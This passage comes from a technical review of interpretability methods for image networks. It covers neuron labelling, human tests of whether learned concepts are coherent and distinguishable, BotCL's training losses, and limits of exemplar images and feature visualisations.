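The obvious remedy is to show images from the whole range of activations. One way is to divide the range into equal steps, as Oikarinen and Weng did with neuron 136, and pick a few images at random from each. The upper steps may contain very few images, because high activations are rare. The alternative is to divide the ranked images into groups of equal size. The top group is then large, and a random sample from it can miss the most activating images, so it makes sense to show those as well. For a sparse autoencoder feature, one would sample from the images with an activation above zero and add some with zero activation for contrast.

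*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) describes what the samples show by giving each concept its own interval of a neuron's activations.

The method in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* calculates the mean and standard deviation of a neuron's activations on inputs that belong to a concept, then assigns the concept an interval around the mean. Widening the interval covers more of the concept's activations but also includes more activations caused by other things.

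Oikarinen and Weng use one weighted description for the whole range. A separate model, SigLIP, estimates for each image how likely it is to contain each concept on a long list. The method then looks for a few concepts whose weighted sum predicts the neuron's activation:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,P(c_i \mid x).$$

A label such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat" means that dogs should activate the neuron more than cats. The weights have to fit all the training images, not just those that activate the neuron most, so a label for neuron 136 has to include dogs.

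In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used human raters to test whether such labels are better. Earlier studies had usually asked people whether a label matched the top images, which favours labels made from those images. In the new study, raters saw a label with 15 images at a time and marked the images that showed what it described. The label's score was the correlation between these answers and the neuron's activations over the whole pool of images. A label scores lower if the neuron is active on images that don't fit it or inactive on images that do.

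Having three people judge all 50,000 images would have cost about $600 per label. The researchers instead selected 90 images for each label, mostly ones where the activation or the predicted presence of the concept was far from average, and weighted each image to correct for the uneven selection. Two people judged each image, at a total cost of $0.72 per label.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two networks, limiting each label to a single concept. The method fitted to the whole range of activations had the highest average correlation, 0.19, while the other four scored between 0.12 and 0.16. Two of those four used language models. They suggest that these two methods did no better than simpler ones partly because focusing on the most strongly activating images made their labels too specific.

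This result should be treated with caution because two of the researchers had developed the winning method, and it relies on SigLIP, which was also used in the scoring. When the researchers left SigLIP out of the step that combines people's answers, the method still came first on both networks, but its lead was not much larger than the statistical uncertainty. INVERT, one of the weaker methods, also uses the ranking of all the images, so using the whole range can't be the only reason the winning method did better.

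A correlation of 0.19 is also low in absolute terms, since it corresponds to about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activations. Mistakes in people's answers lower the correlation somewhat, but one concept is probably not enough to describe most neurons. In an automatic version of the test on ResNet-50, the winning method's score rose from 0.24 with one concept to 0.38 with four to five. But more concepts don't always help. A method that divides the activation range into five parts and gives each part three concepts scored only 0.15, perhaps because its list of concepts contained few of the animal species that these neurons respond to.

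The study tested only neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues think labels based on top images might do better on sparse autoencoder features, which are less likely than neurons to mix several concepts.

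## When a set of concepts is discernible

Understanding a model usually requires looking at many of its concepts, and a set of concepts can be confusing even if each one makes sense alone. The forced-choice test can't detect this, as the example of the two zebra features showed.

There doesn't seem to be a standard definition of when people can tell the concepts in a set apart. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) points out that researchers haven't agreed on a definition of interpretability either. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues, 2023) comes close. It aims to find "unique" concepts, defining each as a "distinct and individual idea or notion that is well-distinguishable from others", but it doesn't specify who has to distinguish the concepts, or how reliably.

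A more specific working definition is that a set of concepts is discernible, for a given group of observers and a given image pool, if two conditions hold:

1. Each concept is coherent, so people can identify something that its exemplars share.
2. People who have seen the exemplars of every concept can assign new exemplars to the right one.

To test the second condition, a researcher could take the 18 images that activate each concept most, show people nine of them, and keep the other nine as test images. The share of concept i's test images that people assign to concept j is a_ij. With m concepts, someone who guesses will be right about 1/m of the time. The condition holds if a_ii is high for every i, for example at least 0.9.

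A high average recognition rate isn't enough to make a set of concepts discernible. Suppose people always recognise 18 of the 20 concepts in a set, but the other two both show zebras. People will guess between those two and be right half the time, so the average is still 95%.

Some test images may be exemplars of two concepts, which makes both answers right, so it makes sense to leave these images out. But if hardly any images remain, the two concepts share nearly all their strongest images, and people can't learn the difference from exemplars.

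### Why a set needs both conditions

The two zebra features show that coherence alone doesn't make a set discernible. The second condition isn't enough either. People can't assign new images to a concept whose exemplars look random, but they can if the exemplars fall into a few clear groups. Suppose one unit responds to apples and sports fields, and another to police vans and dog fur. People will assign a new picture of an apple to the first unit, although apples and sports fields have nothing obvious in common.

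People who interpret a unit as "apples or sports fields" have learned only a list, even if that list could count as a meaning. If they had found a shared feature, they could predict how the unit responds to kinds of image they haven't seen, but they can't work out a third item on the list from apples and sports fields.

An incoherent concept can also pass the second condition by elimination. If 19 of 20 concepts have a clear theme and the last has none, people will assign images that don't fit the other 19 to the last one.

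### Different pools and different observers

The same concepts can be discernible with one image pool and not with another. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, used network dissection to label 123 neurons of a scene classifier twice. They used photographs from ADE20K the first time and from Pascal, another collection with labelled objects, the second time. Sixty of the neurons got very different labels, including these three:

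| Neuron | Label from ADE20K | Label from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 185 | chair | horse |
| 239 | pool table | horse |
| 446 | pool table | TV |

Which neurons seem to be duplicates depends on the pool of images. Labels from an automatic method suggest that neurons 239 and 446 are duplicates when the pool is ADE20K, and that neurons 185 and 239 are when it is Pascal. People who looked at the images might still have told the neurons apart.

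Whether concepts are discernible also depends on who is judging them. The people who sorted drawings into 18 classes for Lovering and Pavlick in effect took an assignment test, but the researchers had designed those classes, so the study doesn't show how well people can sort concepts that a model has learned. Lovering and Pavlick compare people's trouble with clean and fuzzy outlines to mistaking a cat for a skunk, an error that doesn't mean the person lacks the concept of a cat. Likewise, people's failure to tell two of a model's concepts apart doesn't show that the model confuses them.

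### Splitting a polysemantic unit

Many units are incoherent because they are polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units, so some features have to share a unit. If this is right, a feature may still have its own direction in activation space, made of small contributions from many units.

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, looked for such directions by starting from single neurons. They used InceptionV3, a successor of InceptionV1, and a pool with 130 photographs from each class of ImageNet. For a given neuron, their method has four steps:

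1. Take the 100 images that activate the neuron most.
2. Measure the distance between the activation vectors of every two of these images, and merge the images into groups until the remaining groups are further apart than a chosen threshold.
3. Sort the images again into that number of groups with k-means, a standard clustering method, and remove outliers and any group with fewer than five images.
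4. Average the activation vectors in each remaining group and scale the result to length 1.

If C_j is one of the groups, its direction is

$$v_j = \frac{\bar\varphi_j}{\lVert\bar\varphi_j\rVert}, \qquad \bar\varphi_j = \frac{1}{|C_j|}\sum_{x\in C_j}\varphi(x).$$

The researchers then rank the whole pool by activation along v_j, so each direction gets exemplars of its own.

Neuron 35 is the main example. Its top images included apples, sports scenes and three pictures with a net-like pattern. The nets were too few to keep, which left two directions. The top images for one direction showed apples, and those for the other showed sports. Only 52 of the 100 images remained after the third step, so the two groups leave out nearly half of the images that activated the neuron most. But the top images for each direction come from the whole pool, so their coherence isn't just a result of discarding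 the images that didn't fit.

Synthetic exemplars gave similar results. The one for the neuron itself was unrecognisable, but the one for the apple direction had round shapes with a hollow for the stem. The one for the sports direction had large green squares that resembled playing fields. "Sports" may therefore be the wrong name, since a direction that responds to green fields would also have sports scenes among its top images.

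The number of concepts found for a neuron depends on the threshold in the second step. Neuron 1 responds to underwater scenes. With the standard threshold, the method separated general underwater scenes, such as coral, from scuba divers, but with a higher threshold it found a single concept. Both results are reasonable, because "underwater" and "scuba diver" are both coherent themes.

The choice matters because splitting a concept can produce concepts that are harder to tell apart. Splitting the images for a neuron that mixes apples and sports gives two concepts that nobody would confuse. But if a researcher keeps lowering the threshold, the underwater concept might split into divers near the surface and divers near the seabed. Each would be at least as coherent as the original concept, but viewers would struggle to decide which one a new photograph of a diver belongs to.

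Graziani and colleagues applied the same kind of clustering to a different set of directions. They used singular value decomposition to find perpendicular directions along which a layer's activations vary most, then picked those with the greatest effect on the network's output for each class. The direction they found for police vans also responded to dogs. Clustering split it into one direction for the police markings and another for dog fur, but the directions were no longer perpendicular. Most of the original directions needed no splitting, whereas many single neurons had at least two groups among their top images.

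### Finding the odd one out

Both teams checked coherence with an odd-one-out test. A person sees several images that strongly activate one concept and one image that strongly activates another, and has to find the intruder. This should be easy if the concept's own images have a clear theme. People don't have to put the theme into words, which is useful for textures and shapes that have no common name.

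In the study by O'Mahony and colleagues, eight people, three of them experts, answered four such questions and were always right. The researchers used concepts from the first eight neurons and picked images at random from each concept's top images, rather than choosing especially clear cases. Participants also agreed with a proposed label for a set of images 97% of the time.

With four other images beside the intruder, a random guess is right 20% of the time, so 32 correct answers can't be luck. The small number of questions is a bigger problem than the small number of people, because even if only 60% of all such concepts were coherent, four picked at random would all be coherent about 13% of the time.

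Graziani and colleagues asked 30 people ten questions. Each question showed four image cut-outs from one concept and one from another, with each cut-out limited to the part of the image where the concept was active. People found the intruder 88% of the time, which is a score of 0.85 after correcting for guessing as in the forced-choice test.

The difficulty of the test depends heavily on where the intruder comes from. O'Mahony and colleagues took it from another direction they had found from the same starting point. For neuron 35, the intruder could be a football pitch among apples. Anyone can spot it, and finding it shows that the apples look alike, but not whether people could tell this apple concept from another apple concept elsewhere in the network.

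The same test could measure distinctness if the intruder came from the concept that looks most similar. With four zebra images from feature 12 and one from feature 840, people would do no better than chance, even though both features are coherent. A researcher could test both conditions by using some intruders from an unrelated concept and others from the most similar one. Much lower accuracy with the similar intruders would mean that the concepts are coherent but hard to tell apart.

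Similarly, people can agree on a concept's label even when the label doesn't distinguish it from other concepts. Graziani and colleagues asked people whether they accepted labels that others had written, and agreement was above 91% for every question. It was lowest for the concepts the method found for dog breeds, where people disagreed about the kind of animal. If everyone had written "dog" instead, agreement would have been perfect, but the label would have fitted several of the concepts equally well.

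### Ratings of 908 features

In a larger study, *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on CLIP's activations for single image patches. They had online workers rate how consistent the features looked, from 1 (not consistent) to 5 (completely consistent). Each question showed the five images that activated a feature most and marked the regions where the feature was active.

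The workers answered 1,000 questions, and the researchers sought five ratings for each. Of the questions, 908 were about real features, sampled evenly from rare to common. The other 92 were controls, whose images and regions came from features picked at random. Workers rated features as mostly or completely consistent more than half of the time, and as at least "somewhat consistent" more than 80% of the time. They rated rare features as slightly more consistent than common ones, which the researchers expected because common features tend to be more general and appear in more varied images.

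People sometimes saw patterns in the random sets of sentences that Bolukbasi and colleagues used, so some unrelated images probably look consistent too. The controls would have been a useful baseline for how often this happens, but Wittenmayer and colleagues excluded everyone who gave a control more than 3 points, on the grounds that these people had misunderstood the task or answered at random. This probably removed careless workers, but it also removed anyone who honestly saw a theme in unrelated images. The remaining ratings of the controls are therefore low by construction and can't be used as that baseline.

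The ratings don't test whether the features are distinct, because each question shows only one feature. If all 908 features had been copies of one good zebra feature, they would have received excellent ratings.

In another part of the study, workers did see two features together. The researchers had organised the features into parents and children, such as "turtle" and "leatherback turtle", so that the parent is usually active wherever the child is. The workers rated most of these pairs as mostly or fully related. But this isn't evidence that the workers could tell the two features apart, since two identical features would presumably also be rated fully related.

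The researchers also gave the language model GPT-5.5 the images for 1,000 of these pairs and asked which feature was the parent. It judged both features consistent in 727 pairs, but identified a clear parent and child in only 376. In 300 of those, its answer matched the direction the researchers had computed. For the other 351 consistent pairs, five images per feature weren't enough for the model to identify one feature as a more specific version of the other. The two features may look the same in some of these pairs and have no parent-child relation in others, but the published totals don't separate the two cases.

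Any assignment test has a problem when one concept contains another. If one feature represents turtles and another represents leatherback turtles, a new photograph of a leatherback is a correct example of both, so a person who assigns it to "turtle" hasn't made a mistake. One solution is to ask for the most specific concept that fits. People would then need more than a handful of images to recognise that the turtle exemplars include several species and the leatherback exemplars only one.

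### Training concepts to be distinct

Most methods look for distinct concepts only after training, if at all. The sparsity penalty that self-explaining networks use for diversity doesn't compare concepts with one another. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares them directly during training.

The BotCL model represents an image only by its activations for k learned concepts, and a single layer of weights turns these into class scores. For each concept, the model computes an attention map that marks where in the image it detects the concept. The activation h_i(x), between 0 and 1, summarises this map. The model also averages the image's features over the marked region to produce a vector v_i(x) that describes the region's content.

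The consistency loss uses these vectors to make each concept look the same across images. Training processes images in small batches. Write H_i for the images in the batch on which concept i is more active than its average for the batch. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\;\frac{1}{|H_i|(|H_i|-1)}\sum_{\substack{x,x'\in H_i\\ x\neq x'}}\cos\big(v_i(x),\,v_i(x')\big).$$

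The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose a concept is active on three images, and the cosines between their vectors are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The average is 0.8. Because of the minus sign, training lowers the loss by making the vectors more similar.

The distinctiveness loss does the opposite for different concepts. It adds up the vectors of each concept's active images to get an overall vector v̄_i, and then averages the cosine over all pairs of concepts:

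$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos\big(\bar v_i,\,\bar v_j\big).$$

The two losses correspond roughly to the two conditions for a discernible set, but they use the network's own features instead of human judgment. The distinctiveness loss is an average over pairs, so it can be low even when two concepts are identical. With 20 concepts there are 190 pairs. If one pair is identical and all the others have a cosine of 0, the loss is 1/190, or about 0.005. Wang and colleagues multiply this loss by 0.05 before adding it to the rest of the training loss, so the duplicate adds only about 0.0003. The distinctiveness loss therefore pushes concepts apart in general but does little to remove a single redundant pair.

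Training failed when the losses had large weights, so giving them more weight isn't an easy solution. Changing the weights within a moderate range hardly affected accuracy on photographs. Wang and colleagues suggest that many different sets of concepts may classify images about equally well. If so, a researcher can choose concepts that people find easier to tell apart without losing much accuracy, but can't use accuracy to check whether people do find them easier to tell apart.

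They also tested BotCL on generated images in which they knew where every shape was. The images contained up to 15 kinds of shape, five of which determined the classes. They matched each of these five shapes with a concept and measured how often each concept's region covered each shape. *Supplementary Materials of Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) defines distinctiveness as the average difference in coverage between two concepts, taken over all pairs of concepts and all five shapes. With 15 concepts, BotCL scored 0.452, compared with 0.272 for concepts from k-means.

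But an ideal set, in which each concept always covers its own shape and never any other, would score lower than BotCL. Two such concepts differ completely on two of the five shapes and not at all on the other three, so their average difference is 0.4. BotCL can exceed this because its concepts often cover several shapes and can therefore differ on more than two. On a separate measure of how closely each concept keeps to one shape, BotCL scored 0.744 and k-means 0.978. Like the unit for apples and sports fields, BotCL's concepts often mix several things, which can make them more different from one another but also less coherent.

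### How people described BotCL's concepts

Wang and colleagues ran a test with 20 participants per concept for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 30 per concept for bird photographs (CUB). Participants saw images that strongly activate a concept, with the relevant region marked, and chose terms from a fixed list to describe the concept. For digits, they combined a position, such as "upper", with a shape, such as "a horizontal line". For birds, they chose a body part, a colour, a texture, an action and a background. They could choose "None of them" if they saw nothing consistent.

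The researchers calculated three measures from the answers:

- The discovery rate is the share of answers other than "None of them".
- Agreement is how often two participants chose the same term for the same concept. Kinds of term that people used more often count for more.
- Mutual information between concepts measures how similar the answers for two different concepts are, averaged over all pairs. A low value is better.

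The first two measures concern coherence and the third concerns distinctness. For comparison, the researchers also collected answers for concepts whose regions they had marked by hand, and for random scribbles on random images:

| Images | Concepts | Discovery rate | Agreement | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Marked by hand | 1.000 | 0.838 | 0.071 |
| Digits | BotCL | 0.825 | 0.581 | 0.199 |
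| Digits | Random | 0.122 | 0.163 | 0.438 |
| Birds | Marked by hand | 0.949 | 0.595 | 0.512 |
| Birds | BotCL | 0.874 | 0.530 | 0.549 |
| Birds | Random | 0.212 | 0.198 | 0.574 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that BotCL's concepts are close to the hand-marked ones on all three measures, and therefore mutually distinct. The table supports this much better for coherence than for distinctness. One can place BotCL on a scale where the hand-marked concepts are at 0% and the random scribbles at 100%. For birds, BotCL is at 10% for the discovery rate and 16% for agreement, but at 60% for mutual information:

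$$\frac{0.549-0.512}{0.574-0.512} \approx 0.60.$$

By this measure, people's answers for BotCL's bird concepts were more like their answers for random scribbles than those for the hand-marked concepts. For digits, BotCL's figure is about 35%, closer to the hand-marked concepts but still some distance from them.

The figure of 60% is less precise than it looks, because the measure barely works for birds. The hand-marked concepts and the random scribbles are only 0.062 apart, and the standard deviation across pairs of concepts is about 0.03 in each condition. Even concepts that the researchers designed themselves, using terms from the list, did not score as very distinct. So this study can't establish whether BotCL's bird concepts look alike or different.

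The list of terms may be part of the reason. According to *Supplementary Materials of Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, people's answers for birds mostly used a few terms, such as "wing", "leg", "black" and "perching". Suppose one concept responds to the wings of a black bird on a branch and another to its legs. People will describe both as "black" and "perching" and differ only on the body part. The measure then finds the two concepts similar, although anyone who looked at the marked regions could tell them apart. Two concepts could also both respond to wings, one to the tip and one to the shoulder, and the list has no terms for that difference.

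The result for digits is better, but it covers only a few concepts. Twelve of BotCL's 20 digit concepts were never active, so participants saw only the other eight, which form 28 pairs. For birds, they saw all 20. Most participants couldn't identify one of the eight digit concepts because its marked regions were too faint.

Participants in the study described one concept at a time, and the concepts were compared only afterwards, in the statistics. Participants never had to decide which concept an image belonged to. Asking them to do so with the same images would have been a more direct test, since it requires neither a list of terms nor a formula for comparing answers. The study also didn't include a version of BotCL without the distinctiveness loss, so it can't show whether that loss made any difference to people.

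### How the number of pairs grows

A set of m concepts has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and in a discernible set people have to be able to tell every pair apart:

| Concepts | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 8 | 28 |
| 20 | 190 |
| 50 | 1,225 |
| 8,192 | about 33.6 million |
| 16,384 | about 134 million |

Even a low failure rate per pair adds up. If people can tell any given pair apart with a probability of 0.99, and the pairs are independent, the probability that they can tell all 190 pairs apart is

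$$0.99^{190} \approx 0.15.$$

To reach 95% for the whole set, each pair would need a probability of about 0.9997. With 16,384 concepts and a probability of 0.99 per pair, we would expect about 1.3 million pairs that people can't tell apart.

In practice, though, pairs aren't independent. Concepts that look alike tend to come in groups, such as a dozen features for brown dogs. Ten concepts that all look the same account for 45 failed pairs, but removing nine of them, or merging them into the tenth, fixes all 45. For the same number of failures, a set is easier to repair when the failures cluster like this than when they are scattered. The calculation is therefore more a warning about large sets than an estimate for any real dictionary.

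The share of pairs that people can tell apart is also a misleading summary. The 18 classes in the study by Lovering and Pavlick form 153 pairs. Suppose someone always recognises the layout and shape of a drawing but can't see whether its outline is clean or fuzzy. They fail on only nine pairs and can tell the other 94% apart. But every class belongs to one of the nine failed pairs, so they have to guess between two classes each time and assign only about half of the drawings correctly.

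Testing every pair is unaffordable for a large set of concepts. Wittenmayer and colleagues paid $0.10 per question, so five ratings for each of their 8,192 features would have cost about $4,100. At the same rate, five answers for each of the 33.6 million pairs would cost about $17 million. Comparing each feature with only its ten most similar neighbours would reduce this to about $41,000. But finding those neighbours at this scale requires a computed similarity score, and raters would never see a pair that looks alike to people but has a low score.

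### How many concepts people can handle

Even if every pair in a large set were easy to tell apart, people would have to keep all the concepts in mind, or search through them, to assign an image. Ramaswamy and colleagues studied a related limit in explanations that use named concepts, such as "bed" or "lamp". They recruited 125 people online and divided them into groups. Three of the groups saw photographs with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which ones were present:

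| Concepts on the list | Share of present concepts that people found | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds |

People took longer in total when there were more concepts, but still missed more of them. They spent about 2.2 seconds per concept with eight concepts and only 1.4 seconds with 32, so haste may explain part of the decline in accuracy.

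The participants also guessed which of four classes the model had predicted, using scores based on the concepts they had marked. The predictions that followed from their marks were right 63% to 65% of the time, whatever the length of the list. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example images for each class. It was right 60% of the time and needed just 11.6 seconds per image. The extra effort of checking concepts therefore brought little benefit.

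When participants could choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. They knew that explanations with more concepts matched the model's predictions more often, so they gave up some correctness for simplicity. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend staying below 32 concepts per explanation and describe this as an upper bound on what people can handle. But the figure is based mainly on what participants preferred. Participants' performance fell most between 8 and 16 concepts, with no sudden drop at 32. The researchers add that developers looking for faults in a model might accept longer explanations than the study's lay participants did.

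The task may be harder for learned concepts than the study suggests, because its participants could read the names. With unnamed concepts, they would have had to work out from the exemplars what each one represents and remember it. But the comparison isn't exact, because checking an image for 32 things is different from deciding which of 32 concepts it belongs to, where one striking feature may be enough.

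An explanation can be short even when the dictionary behind it is large. The sparse autoencoder that Wittenmayer and colleagues trained uses about 12 of its 8,192 features for each image patch, so a person studying one patch has only about a dozen exemplar sets to compare. Twelve sets form 66 pairs, which people could check. But another patch activates a different set of features. Someone who sees a zebra feature in each of two explanations won't know whether they are the same feature unless they check the feature numbers.

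## Concepts that look alike and differ, or look different and are the same

Two concepts are visually distinct if people can tell their exemplar sets apart. They are functionally distinct if they respond differently to some relevant images or affect the model's output differently. Anyone who judges concepts by their images hopes that these two properties go together, but either can occur without the other:

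| | Functionally distinct | Functionally the same |
|---|---|---|
| Look different | The apple direction and the sports direction that O'Mahony and colleagues found in one neuron | BERT's neuron 221, whose top sentences are about songs in one collection and historical events in another |
| Look alike | Two features in *From Activation to Intervention* with nearly identical images, one for the presence of a pattern and one for its density | A feature and a copy of it with every activation doubled |

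The images give the right answer for apples and sports, and for the doubled copy. But someone who saw only the two sets of sentences for neuron 221 would count two concepts when there is only one, and someone who saw only the two sets of pattern images would mistake two different concepts for the same one.

Exemplar sets are more likely to make two different concepts look the same than to make one concept look like two. Two concepts that respond identically to every image in a pool have the same exemplar set in that pool, apart from ties. So if two sets from the same pool differ, the concepts must respond differently to some image, although the difference may be too small to matter in the model. By this reasoning, one concept can look like two only if the images come from different pools or from different methods of making them. For example, *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes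 a method that draws several synthetic images for the same unit, one for each kind of image it responds to, and these can look unrelated. Identical sets are much weaker evidence that two concepts are the same. In the example with eight images, concepts A and B shared their top three even though they were different concepts.

### Three standards for calling two concepts the same

Whether two concepts are "the same" depends on what one compares. Researchers use at least three standards.

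**Same response.** Two concepts are the same if they respond alike to all relevant images. Achille and Soatto (2022), in *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts*, give a formal version for concepts in general. They consider the set of all possible data through which a concept can show itself, and call two concepts indistinguishable if these sets are identical. For activations, which have degrees, the natural equivalent is

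$$h_i(x) = c\,h_j(x) \quad \text{for all relevant } x,$$

with some positive constant c. The difficulty is that the set of relevant images is usually infinite, while an image pool is finite. Achille and Soatto give the example of a few photographs that someone has labelled "kitchen", which fit "indoors", "furniture" and "white stuff" just as well.

**Same direction.** Two concepts are the same if their directions in activation space point the same way, so that their cosine is 1.

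**Same effect.** Two concepts are the same if changing either of them changes the output in the same way. If g is the part of the network that comes after the layer in question, this means that

$$g\big(\varphi(x)+\alpha v_i\big) = g\big(\varphi(x)+\alpha v_j\big)$$

for all relevant images x and amounts α.

If two plain directions in one layer are the same, they have the same response and, for equal changes, the same effect. But different directions can also have the same response. Suppose that two units have equal activations on every photograph. Their responses are the same, just as Quine's creatures with hearts are also the creatures with kidneys, but their directions are at right angles. If the next layer has a weight of 2 on one unit and 0 on the other, their effects also differ. No exemplar set taken from photographs could show these differences, because both units respond identically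 to every photograph.

Concepts can also have the same effect even though different images activate them. Marconato and colleagues describe a self-driving car that stops for both pedestrians and red lights. If we judge concepts by the decision to stop, "pedestrian" and "red light" are one concept, but different images activate them.

With sparse autoencoders, "the same direction" is ambiguous because each dictionary entry has one direction in the encoder and another in the decoder. Two entries can have nearly the same decoder direction and still respond to different images.

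Even a single direction can have different effects. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that scaling the activations in one layer can switch units in later layers on or off. Suppose a later unit outputs zero until its input exceeds 5, and then outputs the excess. Raising the input from 1 to 3 changes nothing, while raising it from 5 to 7 adds 2 to the output. A test of a direction's effect therefore has to specify which images are used and how large the change is.

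The cosine also depends on where the origin is. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, grouped activation vectors from DINOv2 into clusters and computed the average cosine between the cluster centres. It was 0.298 with the raw vectors and −0.001 after they subtracted the mean. The raw vectors all lie to one side of the origin, which makes them look more alike than they are.

The standard should depend on the purpose. Finding out what a model detects requires comparing responses, while changing its behaviour requires comparing effects. Comparing directions is mainly convenient, since one can compare thousands of them from the weights alone.

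### Fine distinctions

Many networks have detectors for slightly different versions of the same thing, such as curves at neighbouring orientations. Their exemplars will look much alike. Few people would notice that the curves in one set of photographs are tilted ten degrees further than those in another, particularly when the curves also differ in length, thickness and colour.

A tuning curve is better suited to this. It plots a concept's activation against one property while everything else stays the same. Suppose that detectors A and B respond most to curves at 40° and 50°, and that both have the same bell-shaped tuning curve,

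$$h(\theta) = 10\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\theta-\theta_0)^2}{2\cdot 20^2}\right),$$

where θ is the orientation of the curve in the image and θ₀ is the detector's preferred orientation. These are the activations:

| Orientation | A (prefers 40°) | B (prefers 50°) | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 6.07 | 3.25 | 2.82 |
| 40° | 10.00 | 8.82 | 1.18 |
| 45° | 9.69 | 9.69 | 0 |
| 50° | 8.82 | 10.00 | −1.18 |
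| 70° | 3.25 | 6.07 | −2.82 |

A curve at 45° activates both detectors almost as strongly as possible, so it could easily appear in both exemplar sets. The detectors differ most on curves well away from their peaks. At 20°, A's activation is almost twice B's, but neither detector's top images would include such a curve. Comparing top images is therefore a poor way to distinguish two similar concepts.

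However, someone has to decide which property to vary. If A and B have the same tuning curve for orientation but only B requires the curve in the image to be dark, plotting their responses against orientation won't show the difference.

### Patterns that people cannot see

A difference between two concepts can also be almost invisible. In the same paper that compared units with random directions, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network classify it wrongly. They found one for every network and image they tried. They made AlexNet classify pictures of other things as ostriches. The average change was about 0.0065 per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and people could hardly see it.

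Changes that people can't see can alter a network's answer. Yet when the researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% of them correctly.

An output class is a concept with a known name, and here its activation differed greatly between two images that look identical to people. Unlabelled concepts inside the network could be sensitive to such changes too. Suppose one concept responds to the shape of a bird, and another to the same shape together with a faint texture left by the camera. If every bird photograph in the pool has the texture, the two concepts may have the same exemplars, in which case people could not find the difference by studying them.

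Non-robust features are patterns that help a network classify ordinary images but that a tiny change can add or remove. Szegedy and colleagues describe their altered images as improbable cases that random sampling would hardly ever find, and they did not establish that networks rely on such patterns in unaltered photographs. But networks partly shared the sensitivity to small changes. Altered digits made for one small network fooled a larger one 6.6% of the time, while random noise of greater average size never did. Some altered digits also fooled networks trained on different examples, which suggests that part of the sensitivity comes from the data.

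### The same picture for different behaviour

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked when people can rely on synthetic exemplars. They define a visualisation method as unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test images. Their formula for this describes a different case:

$$\exists\, u, v:\quad m(u) = m(v) \;\text{ and }\; u \not\sim v.$$

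Here m(u) is the picture that method m produces for unit u, and u ≁ v means that units u and v behave differently. The definition in words covers units that behave the same but get different pictures, while the formula covers units that behave differently but get the same picture. These are the two mismatched combinations in the table at the start of this section, and a reliable method would have to avoid both. Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can alter the synthetic pictures of its units while hardly changing how the network behaves on natural images.

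They also proved a general limit. In their setting, a unit is a function f that takes an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 and returns an activation between 0 and 1. The viewer gets a perfect visualisation, consisting of the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two values. The viewer must then predict the activation on other images.

A viewer who always guesses the midpoint between the two activations can never be wrong by more than half the range. The first theorem shows that no other rule is guaranteed to do better. For any rule D and any function f, there is another function f′ of the same type that has exactly the same visualisation, and for which

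$$\max_x\,\big|f'(x) - D(x)\big| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2},$$

where D(x) is the rule's prediction for image x. This holds if the viewer knows nothing about f, and also if the viewer knows that f is a neural network, or even a network trained in the usual way to fit data. A second theorem shows that the viewer can't be sure even whether an activation is closer to the highest or to the lowest value.

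An image with just two pixels, x₁ and x₂, shows why. Consider the units

$$u(x) = 0.9\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2, \qquad v(x) = 0.1\,x_1 + 0.9\,x_2.$$

Units u and v both have an activation of 1 when both pixels are white and 0 when both are black, so their visualisations are identical. But if only the first pixel is white, u has an activation of 0.9 and v has 0.1. Even for units this simple, a viewer can't tell them apart from the images that activate them most and least. With only one pixel, a straight line between the two known values would give every other activation, and this is one of the few cases in which Geirhos and colleagues find that a visualisation is enough. If there is a known and low enough limit on how quickly a unit's activation can change between similar images, the viewer can at least tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

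The theorems concern what can be guaranteed for the worst-case function and image, including images that are just noise. They don't contradict the finding of Borowski and colleagues that people could usually pick the more activating of two photographs, because real units may be much more predictable than the worst case. Showing nine photographs instead of one synthetic image also gives the viewer more information. But without some further assumption about the unit, nine known activations don't determine the activation of another image. Assuming that similar-looking images have similar activations would help, but the altered ostrich pictures are counterexamples to that assumption.

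Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary network processes synthetic exemplars the way it processes photographs. They used the method from *Feature Visualization* to make synthetic images for the output units of InceptionV1, whose classes are known. A good synthetic image for "cat" should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. At each layer, they correlated the activations for the synthetic image with those for photographs of the same class. They then rescaled the result so that 1 was the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different classes.

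Through the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic images scored close to 0. In these layers, the response to a synthetic cat was no more similar to the response to a photograph of a cat than the response to a photograph of an airplane was. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that synthetic exemplars do not explain how networks process natural images.

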